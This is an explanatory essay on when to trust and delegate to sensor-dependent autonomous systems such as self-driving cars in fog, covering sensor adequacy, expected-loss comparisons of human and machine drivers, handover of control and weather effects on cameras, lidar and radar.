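# Deciding whether to trust an autonomous system that depends on sensors

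## What is being trusted, who decides and what they need to know

A sensor-dependent autonomous system is a machine that uses sensor data to choose or carry out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, insulin pumps that set their own doses and air-defence systems that fire on incoming missiles. A car whose driver must be ready to take over also counts, because the driver monitors the car's actions but doesn't approve each one. Letting such a machine make a decision means relying on the data its sensors collect, the conclusions its software draws from them and the actions that result. Deciding whether to do so raises questions about both machines and people, and the researchers who study each use some of the same words, especially "trust", to mean different things.

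### A car drives into fog

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second, when it enters fog, and a lorry has stopped somewhere ahead. The car's cameras turn the light that reaches them into images many times a second. Software searches each image for lane markings, vehicles and people, and labels what it finds. If it detects the lorry, it labels it as a stationary vehicle in the same lane. Other software projects the car's path, finds that the lorry is blocking it, and chooses to brake rather than steer or carry on. A command then goes to the brakes.

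Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that needs a watchful human at the wheel. According to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as quoted in the CarComplaints article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, FSD relies on cameras alone and projects a path from the road, signals, vehicles and pedestrians that its software identifies. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining how FSD handles poor visibility, and it has since counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

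Three questions cover the process from sensing to braking. The first is input adequacy, which is whether the sensors deliver the information the decision needs, accurately and in time, in the conditions of use. For example, a car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and half a second of processing adds another 14. If fog hides a stationary lorry until it is 50 metres away, no software can prevent a collision by braking from that speed.

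Processing soundness is whether the system draws justified conclusions from the data it receives, including conclusions about the data themselves, and makes justified choices. When an image washes out to grey, for example, sound software treats the road ahead as unknown rather than empty. Engineers call the ability to detect when a system's own sensing has become too poor, and to respond, degradation detection. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, concerns an alleged failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

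Output accuracy is how often the system's decisions or actions are right, with errors weighted by the harm they do. An error can be a miss, where the system fails to report a real hazard such as the lorry, or a false alarm, where it reports a hazard that isn't there, as when the car brakes for a thick patch of mist. Designers can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. From a grey shape, the software can only estimate the probability that something solid is there, and the designers choose how high that probability must be before the car brakes. Lowering that threshold means the car hits fewer lorries but brakes for more shadows. Needless braking does harm too, since the car behind may run into the back, so the best threshold depends on how common real hazards are and how much harm each kind of error does.

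Any one of the inputs, the reasoning and the action can fail while the other two are sound. If fog hides everything beyond 40 metres, for example, the inputs are inadequate for driving at 100 km/h. But the reasoning and the action are still right if the software detects the loss of contrast and slows the car to 70 km/h, from which it can stop in time.

Or suppose the cameras record the lorry clearly and the car stops well short of it, but only because the software mistook the lorry's tail lights for a red traffic signal. The data was good and the action was correct, but the processing was wrong, and the car might not stop for a lorry with broken tail lights.

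Cases in which only the output fails are harder to find, but they exist. For example, the cameras show a van on the hard shoulder, sharply and in good time. The software rates the van as very likely to stay where it is, which is the right conclusion from everything visible, but the van pulls out. The inputs were not inadequate just because they didn't contain the driver's next move, since no sensor reading contains that and every sensor would fail such a standard. If vans did this often and the resulting crashes were bad, output accuracy would be poor even though nothing had gone wrong earlier in the chain.

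### Where in the machine a fault can lie

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, usually divide the chain into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out these stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to help designers decide how far to automate each one.

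| Stage | In the fog | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Cameras record images of the road | Input adequacy |
| Analysing information | Software labels a shape as a stationary lorry and estimates its distance | Processing soundness |
| Choosing an action | Software selects hard braking | Processing soundness |
| Acting | The brakes slow the car | Output accuracy |

The last row is a loose fit. Brakes can fail on a wet road after a perfect choice, but output accuracy also reflects mistakes made in earlier stages, so a count of crashes isn't enough to locate the fault. The two middle stages are worth keeping separate even though one question covers both. Software might correctly estimate a 30% chance that a shape is a lorry and then choose to carry on at full speed, which is a fault in the choice rather than the analysis.

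The scheme also shows how much a given machine has taken over. A collision-warning device automates the first two stages and leaves the rest to the driver, so an attentive person is still driving when it misses a lorry. FSD automates all four and leaves the driver a veto, which is useful only if the driver knows in time that it's needed. The four stages are less informative about what that driver will do. Replying to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

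### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and delegation

The distinction between a system's competence and people's confidence in it is central to *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Competence is an engineering trait of the hardware and algorithms, and it exists whether or not anyone can observe or measure it. Confidence is a human trait that depends only partly on test results, so a driver who says "I trust this car" is describing herself rather than the car. In MITRE's example, a teenager who grew up with tablets will probably have more confidence in a self-parking car than a man in his sixties who still changes his own oil, though the car is the same for both.

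MITRE treats trustworthiness as a system's real competence relative to the authority people have given it and the consequences of what it might do. A car can therefore become less trustworthy even if none of its parts change. For example, cameras and software good enough to assist an alert driver may be far from good enough to drive the car while that person sleeps.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its advice, and it also depends on the person's intentions and circumstances. A driver may trust the car but steer by hand because engaging the system isn't worth the effort, or distrust it but use it anyway because they are exhausted.

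Some researchers use "trust" to mean the willingness to take the risk, while others use it to mean the attitude behind that willingness. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, trace much of the confusion in the field to this double usage. Their example is a driver who says he has faith in a navigation system's rush-hour routes and then stays on the usual road. In their account, people compare how well they expect to do with the machine and without it, and a decision is appropriate when it matches the option that actually offers the better prospects. An accurate opinion of the machine is therefore not enough, because someone who correctly judges a car's performance in fog can still choose badly by overrating his own eyesight.

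Delegation means granting authority over a decision under stated conditions, with or without human supervision. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, point out that trust comes in degrees, but a person either delegates or doesn't, depending on whether their trust is sufficient. The threshold varies with the stakes and the person's willingness to take risks. After delegating, people can still rely on the system to different degrees. For example, a driver who has switched the system on may read a newspaper or keep a foot over the brake pedal.

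*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) emphasises that handing over a task also shifts responsibility and accountability. The paper is mainly about software agents that pass work to one another, but several of the task characteristics it lists also apply to the car: how serious a failure would be, how easily the result can be verified, and whether it can be reversed. A person can check a drafted email before sending it, but nobody can check a braking decision in the half second available or undo a collision.

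The aim, on most accounts, is calibration, which for a person means that trust matches trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust above the machine's capability overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it distrust, which leads people to leave useful automation switched off. They also call for temporal specificity, which means that trust should follow the machine's capability from moment to moment. This matters a great deal in fog, because a car can lose much of its competence within seconds of entering a fog bank, while the driver, after months of driving in clear weather, still trusts it as much as before.

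MITRE says that trust in a system should never exceed its trustworthiness, then restates this as a requirement that the system's authority match its demonstrated competence. These rules differ because demonstrated competence, meaning the competence someone has evidence for, may be very different from real competence in conditions nobody has tested, and whether a car stops in time depends on its real competence. MITRE's remedy is to constrain a system at first and relax the constraints as confidence grows.

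The probability that a system will fail is not enough to decide how to use it, because the right precautions also depend on why it fails. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that in commercial dealings talk of trust adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone, who wrote partly to refute him, reply that a probability has to come from beliefs about the other party, and that different beliefs call for different precautions even when the probability is the same. Williamson's view has more force for a car, which has no character to assess, than for a business partner, but their reply still applies. Two cars might crash equally often per million kilometres, one because its cameras fail in fog and the other because its software errs unpredictably. The driver of the first can take over in fog, but the driver of the second can't tell when to take over.

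### Whose purpose the machine serves

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability and track record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. These three parallel ability, integrity and benevolence, which organisational researchers identify as bases of trust in people. Trust based on only one of the three tends to be fragile, which is a reason to worry about drivers who know their car only from uneventful trips.

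Lee and See's "performance" corresponds quite closely to the accuracy of the output, and their "process" corresponds to the soundness of the processing. They have no separate category for sensors. MITRE comes closer to having one, because it treats perceiving the surroundings correctly through sensor data as a critical part of competence.

The three questions about inputs, processing and outputs don't cover purpose, which is their most serious omission. A car could receive perfect images, process them soundly and act accurately, yet serve a goal that isn't its passenger's. Economists study the human version as the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent whose motives differ from their own. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they point out that designers can create a similar mismatch by giving a system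 an imperfect or incomplete objective.

The braking threshold shows how this could happen without anyone behaving badly. Suppose owners often complain about needless braking but rarely about missed lorries, because few have met a stationary lorry in fog. A maker that wants fewer complaints raises the threshold. The car still does what its maker intended, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Output accuracy weighs errors by harm, so somebody has to choose the weights. The car has improved by the maker's weights but got worse by those of a passenger who fears a high-speed collision far more than a jolt. The two sides could agree on every test result, so more testing won't settle the matter, but disclosing the threshold or letting someone other than the maker set it might.

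Pedestrians and other drivers have a stake in the weights as well, and they never chose to delegate anything.

### The user and the regulator

Makers design every such machine for particular operating conditions, including places, weather and speeds. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. A maker might specify motorways, daylight and speeds up to a stated limit. Fog is a difficult boundary because it has no clear edge, unlike a motorway, which ends at a sign. Visibility can fall from 300 metres to 60 over a minute or two, and either the driver or the car has to notice that the conditions no longer hold. NHTSA separates conditions the vehicle can overcome from those it cannot. Wipers generally deal with rain and headlights with darkness, but neither removes fog.

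The user decides whether to trust the system for one trip, and often only for the next minute. She knows things that no official does, such as how tired she is and how familiar the road is to her. She can learn about the machine from the manual, the dashboard, friends and her own past trips, but probably not how far away its cameras can detect a lorry in fog. Based on reports of the nine FSD crashes, NHTSA suggested that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene.

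Personal experience is a poor guide to rare failures. If a car fails dangerously once in a million trips, someone who makes 700 trips a year would wait more than 1,400 years, on average, to see it happen. A million such cars, each making two trips a day, would have an average of two dangerous failures a day.

The regulator has to consider that second figure. It decides in advance for a whole fleet, on behalf of drivers who vary in skill and attention, and it can't adjust its decision as fog thickens on a particular road. But it has the legal power to demand documents. NHTSA has told Tesla to supply the greatest distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which is evidence on inputs. It has also asked how the system identifies an obscured view and how long it then takes to alert the driver, which bears on processing. Mileage in each driving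 mode and logs and video from the crashes bear on outputs. Finally, the agency has asked which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all, which a driver at the edge of a fog bank needs to know more urgently than the agency does but has no way to find out.

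## Calculating when delegation is worth the risk

Whether a driver should let her car drive in fog depends on how its errors compare with her own, and on how much harm each kind of error does. For tasks that consist of detecting a failure, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offered a simple criterion, which is to assign the task to the human or machine with the better expected value, meaning the average result over many decisions. The method resembles signal detection theory, which sorts yes-or-no judgements into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Researchers use that theory for people, machines and combinations of the two, according to *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*.

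### Expected loss in clear air and in fog

Some of the inputs are the same whoever decides: the probability p that a hazard is present, the harm M of a miss and the harm F of a false alarm. The miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f differ between the human and the machine. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss per decision is

L = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

The part before the plus sign is the loss from misses, and the part after it is the loss from false alarms. Delegation is worthwhile when L is lower for the machine.

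Suppose a hazard is present in 1% of decisions, and we assign a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 100 to a miss. The losses below are based on invented error rates.

| Conditions | Who decides | Misses | False alarms | Loss from misses | Loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Human | 10% | 1% | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| Clear air | Machine | 2% | 3% | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
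| Fog | Human | 20% | 1% | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| Fog | Machine | 30% | 3% | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.330 |

In clear air the machine's loss is less than half the human's, even though it brakes needlessly three times as often. In fog the human makes both kinds of error less often.

Letting the machine drive all the time therefore makes sense only if fewer than about a third of decisions are made in fog. If that share is q, the machine's average loss is 0.050 + 0.280q and the human's is 0.110 + 0.100q, which are equal when q is 0.060/0.180, or about one third. The same car would therefore have a lower average loss than a human driver in a dry city, but a higher one in a valley that is foggy half the time.

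The answer also depends on how common hazards are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If hazards are present in only 0.1% of decisions, the human does better even in clear air, with a loss of 0.020 against the machine's 0.032, because there are fewer hazards to miss but just as many chances to brake unnecessarily. The two losses are equal when hazards are present in about one decision in 400. If hazards are present in 1% of decisions, a miss has to be about 25 times as bad as a false alarm for the machine to do better in clear air.

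### Handing control back

So far, either the human or the machine has driven the whole trip. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that designers should ask who does what and when, since neither the human nor the machine is always better. Here the obvious arrangement is for the machine to drive in clear air and return control to the human when it detects fog. How a machine can detect that its own sensing has deteriorated is a separate matter, but the value of detecting it is easy to calculate.

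Suppose 20% of decisions are made in fog. The average loss is 0.130 if the human always drives and 0.106 if the machine always does. The table shows what happens when the machine hands over control for some or all of the decisions in fog, either to a ready driver, who misses 20% of hazards as before, or to a distracted one, who misses 40%.

| Share of fog detected | Ready driver | Distracted driver |
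|---|---|---|
| None | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 50% | 0.094 | 0.114 |
| 90% | 0.084 | 0.120 |
| 100% | 0.082 | 0.122 |

With a ready driver, better fog detection helps and makes delegation worthwhile in foggier places. A machine that detects half the fog beats the human until about half of all driving is foggy, rather than a third. With a distracted driver, better detection makes things worse, because each handover moves a decision from a machine that misses 30% of hazards to a person who misses 40%. Better detection helps only if the driver misses less than about 32% of hazards.

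Errors in detecting fog cause two further problems. If the machine mistakes clear air for fog, it gives up its advantage of 0.060 per decision without any benefit. If it misses real fog, the driver gets no warning and has to infer that something is wrong from a few scattered mistakes. Tan et al. call this silent reliability degradation.

A handover can go badly wrong even when the machine detects that it has reached its limit. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a 1994 crash near Chicago in which ice built up on the wings of an ATR-72 airliner while the autopilot countered a tendency to turn right. The crew could see the ice, but not how much the autopilot was correcting. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, it disengaged, as its designers intended. The aircraft rolled sharply to the right, and the surprised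 crew couldn't recover. Experiments on drivers have measured how long people need to regain control, and a realistic calculation would use the miss rate of someone who has just been interrupted.

Readiness can also decline without anyone noticing. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models a person and an automated checker looking for errors together. The total evidence, I, is the sum of baseline evidence, a contribution from the person's skill and a contribution from the checker. The miss rate is Φ(a − b√I), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a depends on the false-alarm rate people will tolerate, and b is the size of the error. Suppose the tolerated false-alarm rate is 5%, b is 1, the baseline evidence is 1, the person contributes 4 and the checker contributes 11. Together they miss about 1% of errors. If the person's contribution halves through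 lack of practice, they miss about 2%, a change few organisations would notice. But if the checker breaks down, the skilled person misses 28% of errors and the unpractised one misses 47%.

Sometimes control should pass from the human to the machine. Inagaki analysed who should decide whether to abort a take-off when an alert reports an engine failure. To abort, the crew must recognise the alert, judge the situation and start braking within one or two seconds. The rule is to abort below a critical speed, called V1, and continue above it. His model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation and for pilots who hesitate. By comparing expected losses given an alert, he proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate.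 Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

The same reasoning applies to the car in fog. The human misses fewer lorries on average, but a person who gets control one second before a collision cannot use that advantage, so the machine should brake.

### When a machine should decline to decide

Handing over a decision is one way of declining to make it. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline while studying machines that read printed characters, which could reject a smudged letter instead of guessing. Under Chow's rule, declining has its own loss, and the machine picks whichever option, including declining, has the lowest expected loss. In the simplest case, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of t, the machine answers only if its probability of being wrong is below t.

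Let r be the car software's estimate of the probability that a grey shape is solid. The expected loss is 100r for carrying on and 1 − r for braking, so with only those two options, the car should brake whenever r is above about 1%. Now suppose it can also decline, with a loss of 0.5. It should carry on if r is below 0.5%, brake if r is above 50%, and decline anywhere between. If the loss from declining is more than 0.99, as it might be with a sleeping driver, the car should never decline, because either braking or carrying on will always have a lower expected loss.

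The rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. If the software wrongly estimates a 0.1% chance of a lorry ahead from a washed-out image, the car will carry on, so the estimates need to be well calibrated in fog as well as in clear air.

A moving car also can't withhold a decision as a character reader can. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that lacks information on whether the road ahead is slippery. It has to keep driving, since it cannot and should not stop instantly. Slowing down is often the closest alternative, and unlike a handover, it doesn't require a driver who is awake.

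### Combining confidence in inputs, processing and outputs

The miss rate in the formula covers the whole chain from sensors to brakes. For example, the machine's 30% miss rate in fog might consist of 25% of cases in which the cameras fail to show the lorry in time and 5% in which they do show it but the software overlooks it. Even with perfect software, the machine would still miss the lorry in 25% of cases, so the maker should work on the cameras.

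Often, though, people have a separate level of confidence in each stage and want a single figure. Multiplying these levels to get the probability of a correct decision assumes that the stages fail independently and that any failure leads to a wrong decision, and neither assumption is safe. If someone is 90% sure that the inputs are adequate, 90% sure that the processing is sound and 90% sure of the output, the product is 73%. That is the probability that all three are in order if the first assumption holds, and the probability of a correct decision if both hold.

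Fog can wash out an image and also expose the software to conditions unlike any in its training data, so both stages fail together. Three stages that each work 90% of the time will all work 90% of the time if they always fail together, but only 70% of the time if their failures never overlap. Multiplying the three rates gives about 73%, near the bottom of that range, so multiplication usually underestimates the reliability of a chain of stages.

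For backups, multiplying the failure rates errs the other way and underestimates the risk, which is more dangerous. Suppose a driver supervises the machine in fog. The machine misses 30% of hazards and the driver misses 20%, so multiplying suggests that both will miss only 6%. But both will do worst in the densest fog, so they will tend to miss the same hazards. If the machine misses every hazard that the driver misses, the pair misses 20%, the same as the driver alone.

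*Systems with Human Monitors* analyses a similar arrangement, in which a person and an automated monitor watch noisy, partly correlated signals. Designers usually set the monitor's alarm threshold to optimise the monitor's own detection and false-alarm rates. According to the analysis, that setting isn't best for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms.

Even when a person and a machine work together ideally, their combined sensitivity (how well they separate hazards from everything else) is limited. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) cites a result that, under simplifying assumptions, this limit is the square root of the sum of their squared individual sensitivities. For example, a person with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a machine with a sensitivity of 2 can reach at most 2.5 together.

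In the ResQu model, the person also revises the probability of a hazard after each output from the machine. In the fog example, if the machine gives no warning in clear air, the chance that a hazard is present falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,800, and the driver can reasonably relax. In fog, it falls only to about 1 in 320. A driver who hasn't realised that the machine is less reliable in fog will therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 15, and will probably be watching less carefully when the machine is more likely to miss a hazard.

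Multiplication also gives the wrong answer when processing makes up for a bad input. If mist hides a lorry that the cameras saw a second earlier, good software can still use its last recorded position. Suppose inputs are adequate 90% of the time, and the car acts correctly in 98% of those cases and in 60% of the others. It then acts correctly about 94% of the time overall, but multiplying 90% by 98% gives 88%.

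Other errors don't affect the decision. Rakow points out that a car approaching a crossing has to slow down for pedestrians regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. The number does matter if the car is choosing between waiting and taking a detour. An input can be adequate for one decision and inadequate for another made at the same moment, so a single figure for confidence in the sensors doesn't mean much unless it refers to a specific decision.

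Where possible, it is better to measure how often the whole system is right in each set of conditions. Evidence about the separate stages is then most useful for judging whether those results will hold somewhere new.

### Objections to expected value

The most practical objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Sheridan himself later wrote, in a passage Inagaki quotes, that the data needed to compare people with machines depend on context and are mostly unavailable. The probabilities aren't stable either, so a miss rate from one cockpit or dashboard may not apply to another. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 accidents and attributed almost all of them to poor design of the human-machine system, which is preventable, rather than to random failure.

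However, the calculation often needs less precision than this suggests. In the example, the human should drive in fog if the machine misses more than about 18% of hazards there. A regulator doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 30% or 40%, as long as it can show that the figure is well above 18%. If the plausible range runs from 10% to 30%, the formula can't determine who should drive, but it shows which quantity to measure next.

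Expected value also ignores how losses are distributed. Human drivers mostly err separately, whereas a faulty software update could affect a million cars on the same foggy morning. One response is to count simultaneous crashes as worse than the same number of separate ones. Another is to use a different criterion, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss some. Minimax, a well-known one, picks the option whose worst case is least bad. In the example it would always choose the human, whose worst figure is 0.210 against the machine's 0.330. But if only 1% of driving is foggy, the human's average loss is 0.111 and the machine's is 0.053, so choosing the human roughly doubles the average loss. Minimax therefore seems hard to justify for ordinary collisions, though it is much easier to justify for a nuclear plant.

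It isn't always obvious what to count as a loss. Inagaki describes simulations of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant. The procedure was quickest when the computer gave operators a limited time to veto each action, but the operators' workload was lowest when the computer acted and then informed them.

Delegation can also shift risk onto people who never agreed to it. Suppose the human's clear-air loss of 0.110 consists of 0.080 to people in the car and 0.030 to pedestrians, while the machine's loss of 0.050 consists of 0.010 to people in the car and 0.040 to pedestrians. Total harm falls by more than half, but harm to pedestrians rises by a third. Some pedestrians are also passengers, which partly supports judging the machine by total expected harm. A more convincing response is to calculate the loss for each group separately and require that no group end up worse off than under human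 drivers. This rule would protect pedestrians, though it would also exclude some machines that save lives overall, unless their makers could shift the balance by changing the braking threshold.

The last objection concerns responsibility. Sifakis and Harel (*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, 2023) think the real danger is that computers will replace large numbers of responsible and accountable people in critical decisions. The formula has no term for accountability. The usual reply is that the law can hold a maker liable for its machine, so society can choose the safer decision-maker and assign responsibility separately. This works fairly well for compensation. It works less well if the maker can't explain why the machine acted as it did, and it doesn't help at all if the law blames a supervising driver who had no time to intervene.

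### Matching trustworthiness to the task

The expected-loss criterion only compares the candidates, so the best one may still be unacceptable. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the 2007 Turing Award, described an absolute standard in his Heidelberg Laureate Forum lecture, *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*. He plots a task's criticality against the system's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The diagonal is the "automation frontier", and people can trust a system with a task if its trustworthiness at least matches the task's criticality. Douglas (2019) summarizes the lecture in *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics*, describing criticality as the severity of an error's impact and trustworthiness as the system's ability to behave as expected despite mishaps.

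A machine can pass either test and fail the other. In fog the human does better than the machine, at 0.210 against 0.330, but both figures may be too high for anyone to drive at 100 km/h. A machine that falls short of the absolute standard may still be safer than the people it would replace, and then refusing to use it means more people die. Sifakis says European policy follows a precautionary principle, under which people don't use something potentially harmful, whatever its benefits, unless they can assess the harm precisely. This principle is more persuasive for a new activity than for driving, because human drivers already kill people.

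It's also hard to place a real system on the plot. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, find that researchers on autonomous systems appear to lack an agreed, measurable set of trustworthiness characteristics. Civil aviation at least has a numerical requirement, which Sifakis gives as roughly one failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. But failure rates that low are very hard to estimate from operating records.

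In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue that current practices can't deliver the trustworthiness that increasingly critical autonomous systems will need, and that adding sensors, safety components and test cases won't be enough. Sifakis and Harel later wrote that these systems probably won't inspire as much confidence as aircraft do, and recommended less ambitious systems that divide the work between people and machines. But they consider it very risky to have a human supervise a car on autopilot, because the person needs enough information and time to understand the situation before acting. Both positions are reasonable, and together they leave designers few options.

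One way to reduce the risk is to restrict where and when the machine operates. Sifakis and Harel note that confining a car to a limited, mapped area makes its surroundings much more predictable and perception much easier. In the fog example, a car that does not set off when the forecast is bad may keep its share of foggy driving well below one third without better cameras. Its owner also learns that it won't drive before the journey begins, when she can still take the train.

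## Measuring whether the sensors see enough

A car can set off in clear air and still run into fog, so its owner needs to know how far ahead its sensors can detect an obstacle in the conditions it might meet. The owner can then compare that distance with the distance the car needs.

### How far a car needs to see

To avoid a stationary object, a car has to detect it from at least as far away as the distance it covers before stopping. That distance is

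d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 15 metres before it starts braking and 75 metres while braking. It therefore needs to detect a stopped lorry from 90 metres away.

The same formula gives the highest safe speed for a given detection range. If fog cuts the range to 50 metres, the car should drive no faster than about 22 m/s. Bad weather often makes the road slippery, so the table also shows the result for weaker braking.

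| Detection range | Safe speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Safe speed, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| 50 m | 22 m/s (78 km/h) | 18 m/s (65 km/h) |
| 20 m | 13 m/s (46 km/h) | 11 m/s (39 km/h) |

The delay has to include all the time the software takes to confirm a detection. If it needs several images to confirm the lorry, and this raises the delay to one second, the car needs 105 metres at 30 m/s instead of 90.

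The sensor also has to record enough detail at that distance. If a camera has 2,880 pixels across a 20-degree field of view, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 90 metres away spans about 46 of them. With a lens that covers 120 degrees, the same pedestrian spans about 8, which may be too few to identify a person.

A maker may measure a sensor's range in very different conditions from those the system will face. For example, one lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses, has a stated range of 220 metres. That is the distance at which it gets at least three returns from a target that reflects 10% of the light. A buyer can't tell from this figure how far away the lidar can detect a lorry in fog.

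### Cameras, lidar and radar in bad weather

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which the air removes 95% of the light in a beam. A lidar pulse travels to an object and back, so at that distance only 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of its light gets through. Fog droplets near the sensor also reflect some of the pulse, and this reflection can be stronger than the one from the object. The lidar simulation in *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of foggy driving scenes, includes both effects.

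Lidar's range can therefore be shorter than the visibility. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites studies that found no lidar points beyond 20 metres when visibility was 50 metres. A car that relied on such a lidar should drive at no more than 46 km/h, rather than the 78 km/h that a 50-metre range would allow.

Some published figures for how much fog weakens lidar signals are probably much too low. The review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* lists a loss of 50 to 100 decibels per kilometre for a common type of lidar when visibility is below 50 metres. But when visibility is 50 metres, fog removes about 95% of visible light over that distance, which is a loss of 13 decibels, or 260 decibels per kilometre. Fog scatters the near-infrared light that lidars use about as strongly as visible light, so lidar signals should weaken at a similar rate.

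Part of the loss happens inside the sensor, because typical lidars keep only the two or three strongest peaks in the light that returns along each laser ray. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded all the returning light. They parked cars 10 to 20 metres from an experimental lidar and used a machine to put fog in between. When fog cut the cars' reflections to between 40% and 70% of their clear-air strength, the car's reflection was among the three strongest peaks for about 66% of the rays that should have hit it. When the reflections were below 40%, this fell to 34.9%.

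This doesn't mean a typical lidar would miss two-thirds of the cars, because a car 15 metres away takes up nearly 8,000 of this lidar's rays, and a third of them may be plenty. At 90 metres the car takes up only about 200, and the light may have to cross six times as much fog. The experiment suggests that lidars could detect more in fog if they also passed on the weaker peaks.

Tests in natural weather produce messier results. From January 2022 to March 2024, researchers from the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office pointed cameras, lidars and radars at fixed targets up to 250 metres away, while instruments across the site measured the rain and fog. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes a few of those days in detail. During a downpour that peaked at 112 mm of rain an hour, with some hail, the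 radar signal from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal power.

Later that day, in rain of less than 7 mm an hour, drops settled on the window in front of the camera and at times blurred its images more than the downpour had. On a foggy morning, the radar signal kept weakening for hours while visibility stayed about the same. The team attributed this to water building up on the targets and the sensor.

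All three kinds of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain, so a weather report is a poor guide to how well a car's sensors are working. Smith and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say how severe the weather must be before a sensor can no longer be trusted. This is a problem for makers who want to define a car's operating conditions by rainfall or visibility. The camera results may be too favourable, because the team left out images in which drops hid the target or the contrast was too low. Airflow over a moving car might clear some of the water, but spray from other vehicles would add more.

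Radar usually works best in bad weather. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates it "very good" in those conditions and both cameras and lidar "poor". Car radars use waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog barely affects them. Raindrops are much closer to the waves in size, so they weaken the signal more.

Glare can hide one object while leaving the rest of an image clear. *FlareX* (2025) shows examples in which lens flare made bicycles and motorcycles undetectable. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested a driving model that planned paths from camera images of 688 scenes. With clean images, 16.1% of the paths led to a collision. Moderate glare over the hazard raised the rate to 19.9% (26 more scenes), but with the glare elsewhere in the image it was 15.7%. Stronger glare over the hazard raised the rate to 20.9%, and the model planned to travel about 5%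 further in the next five seconds, so it wasn't slowing down to compensate. These were planned paths rather than real crashes, and no real car could have a collision rate near 16%, so the differences between conditions matter more than the rates themselves.

Glare may also make software detect things that don't exist. Cummings (2026) thinks false detections may explain the largest category of self-driving-car crashes, in which the car brakes when nothing is in its way and the vehicle behind hits it. Low sun is one possible cause of these false detections.

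Artificial weather makes tests easier to repeat, but it has limits. The sprinklers at the track used for *REHEARSE-3D*, a dataset of sensor readings in artificial rain, can produce 10 mm an hour over 112 metres, but 25 mm an hour over only 56 metres, so testers can't check whether a car detects an object through 90 metres of the heavier rain. In another dataset, which Smith and colleagues describe, the lidar recorded the showers from the sprinklers as vertical pillars.

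### Satellite navigation and a number for trust

Aviation has the most exact measure of trust in an input. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, and that position can be badly wrong without any obvious sign. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, therefore requires navigation systems to have "integrity". Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines this, in nearly the same words as ICAO, as a measure of the trust that users can place in the correctness of a system's information. Integrity includes the system's ability to warn users in time.

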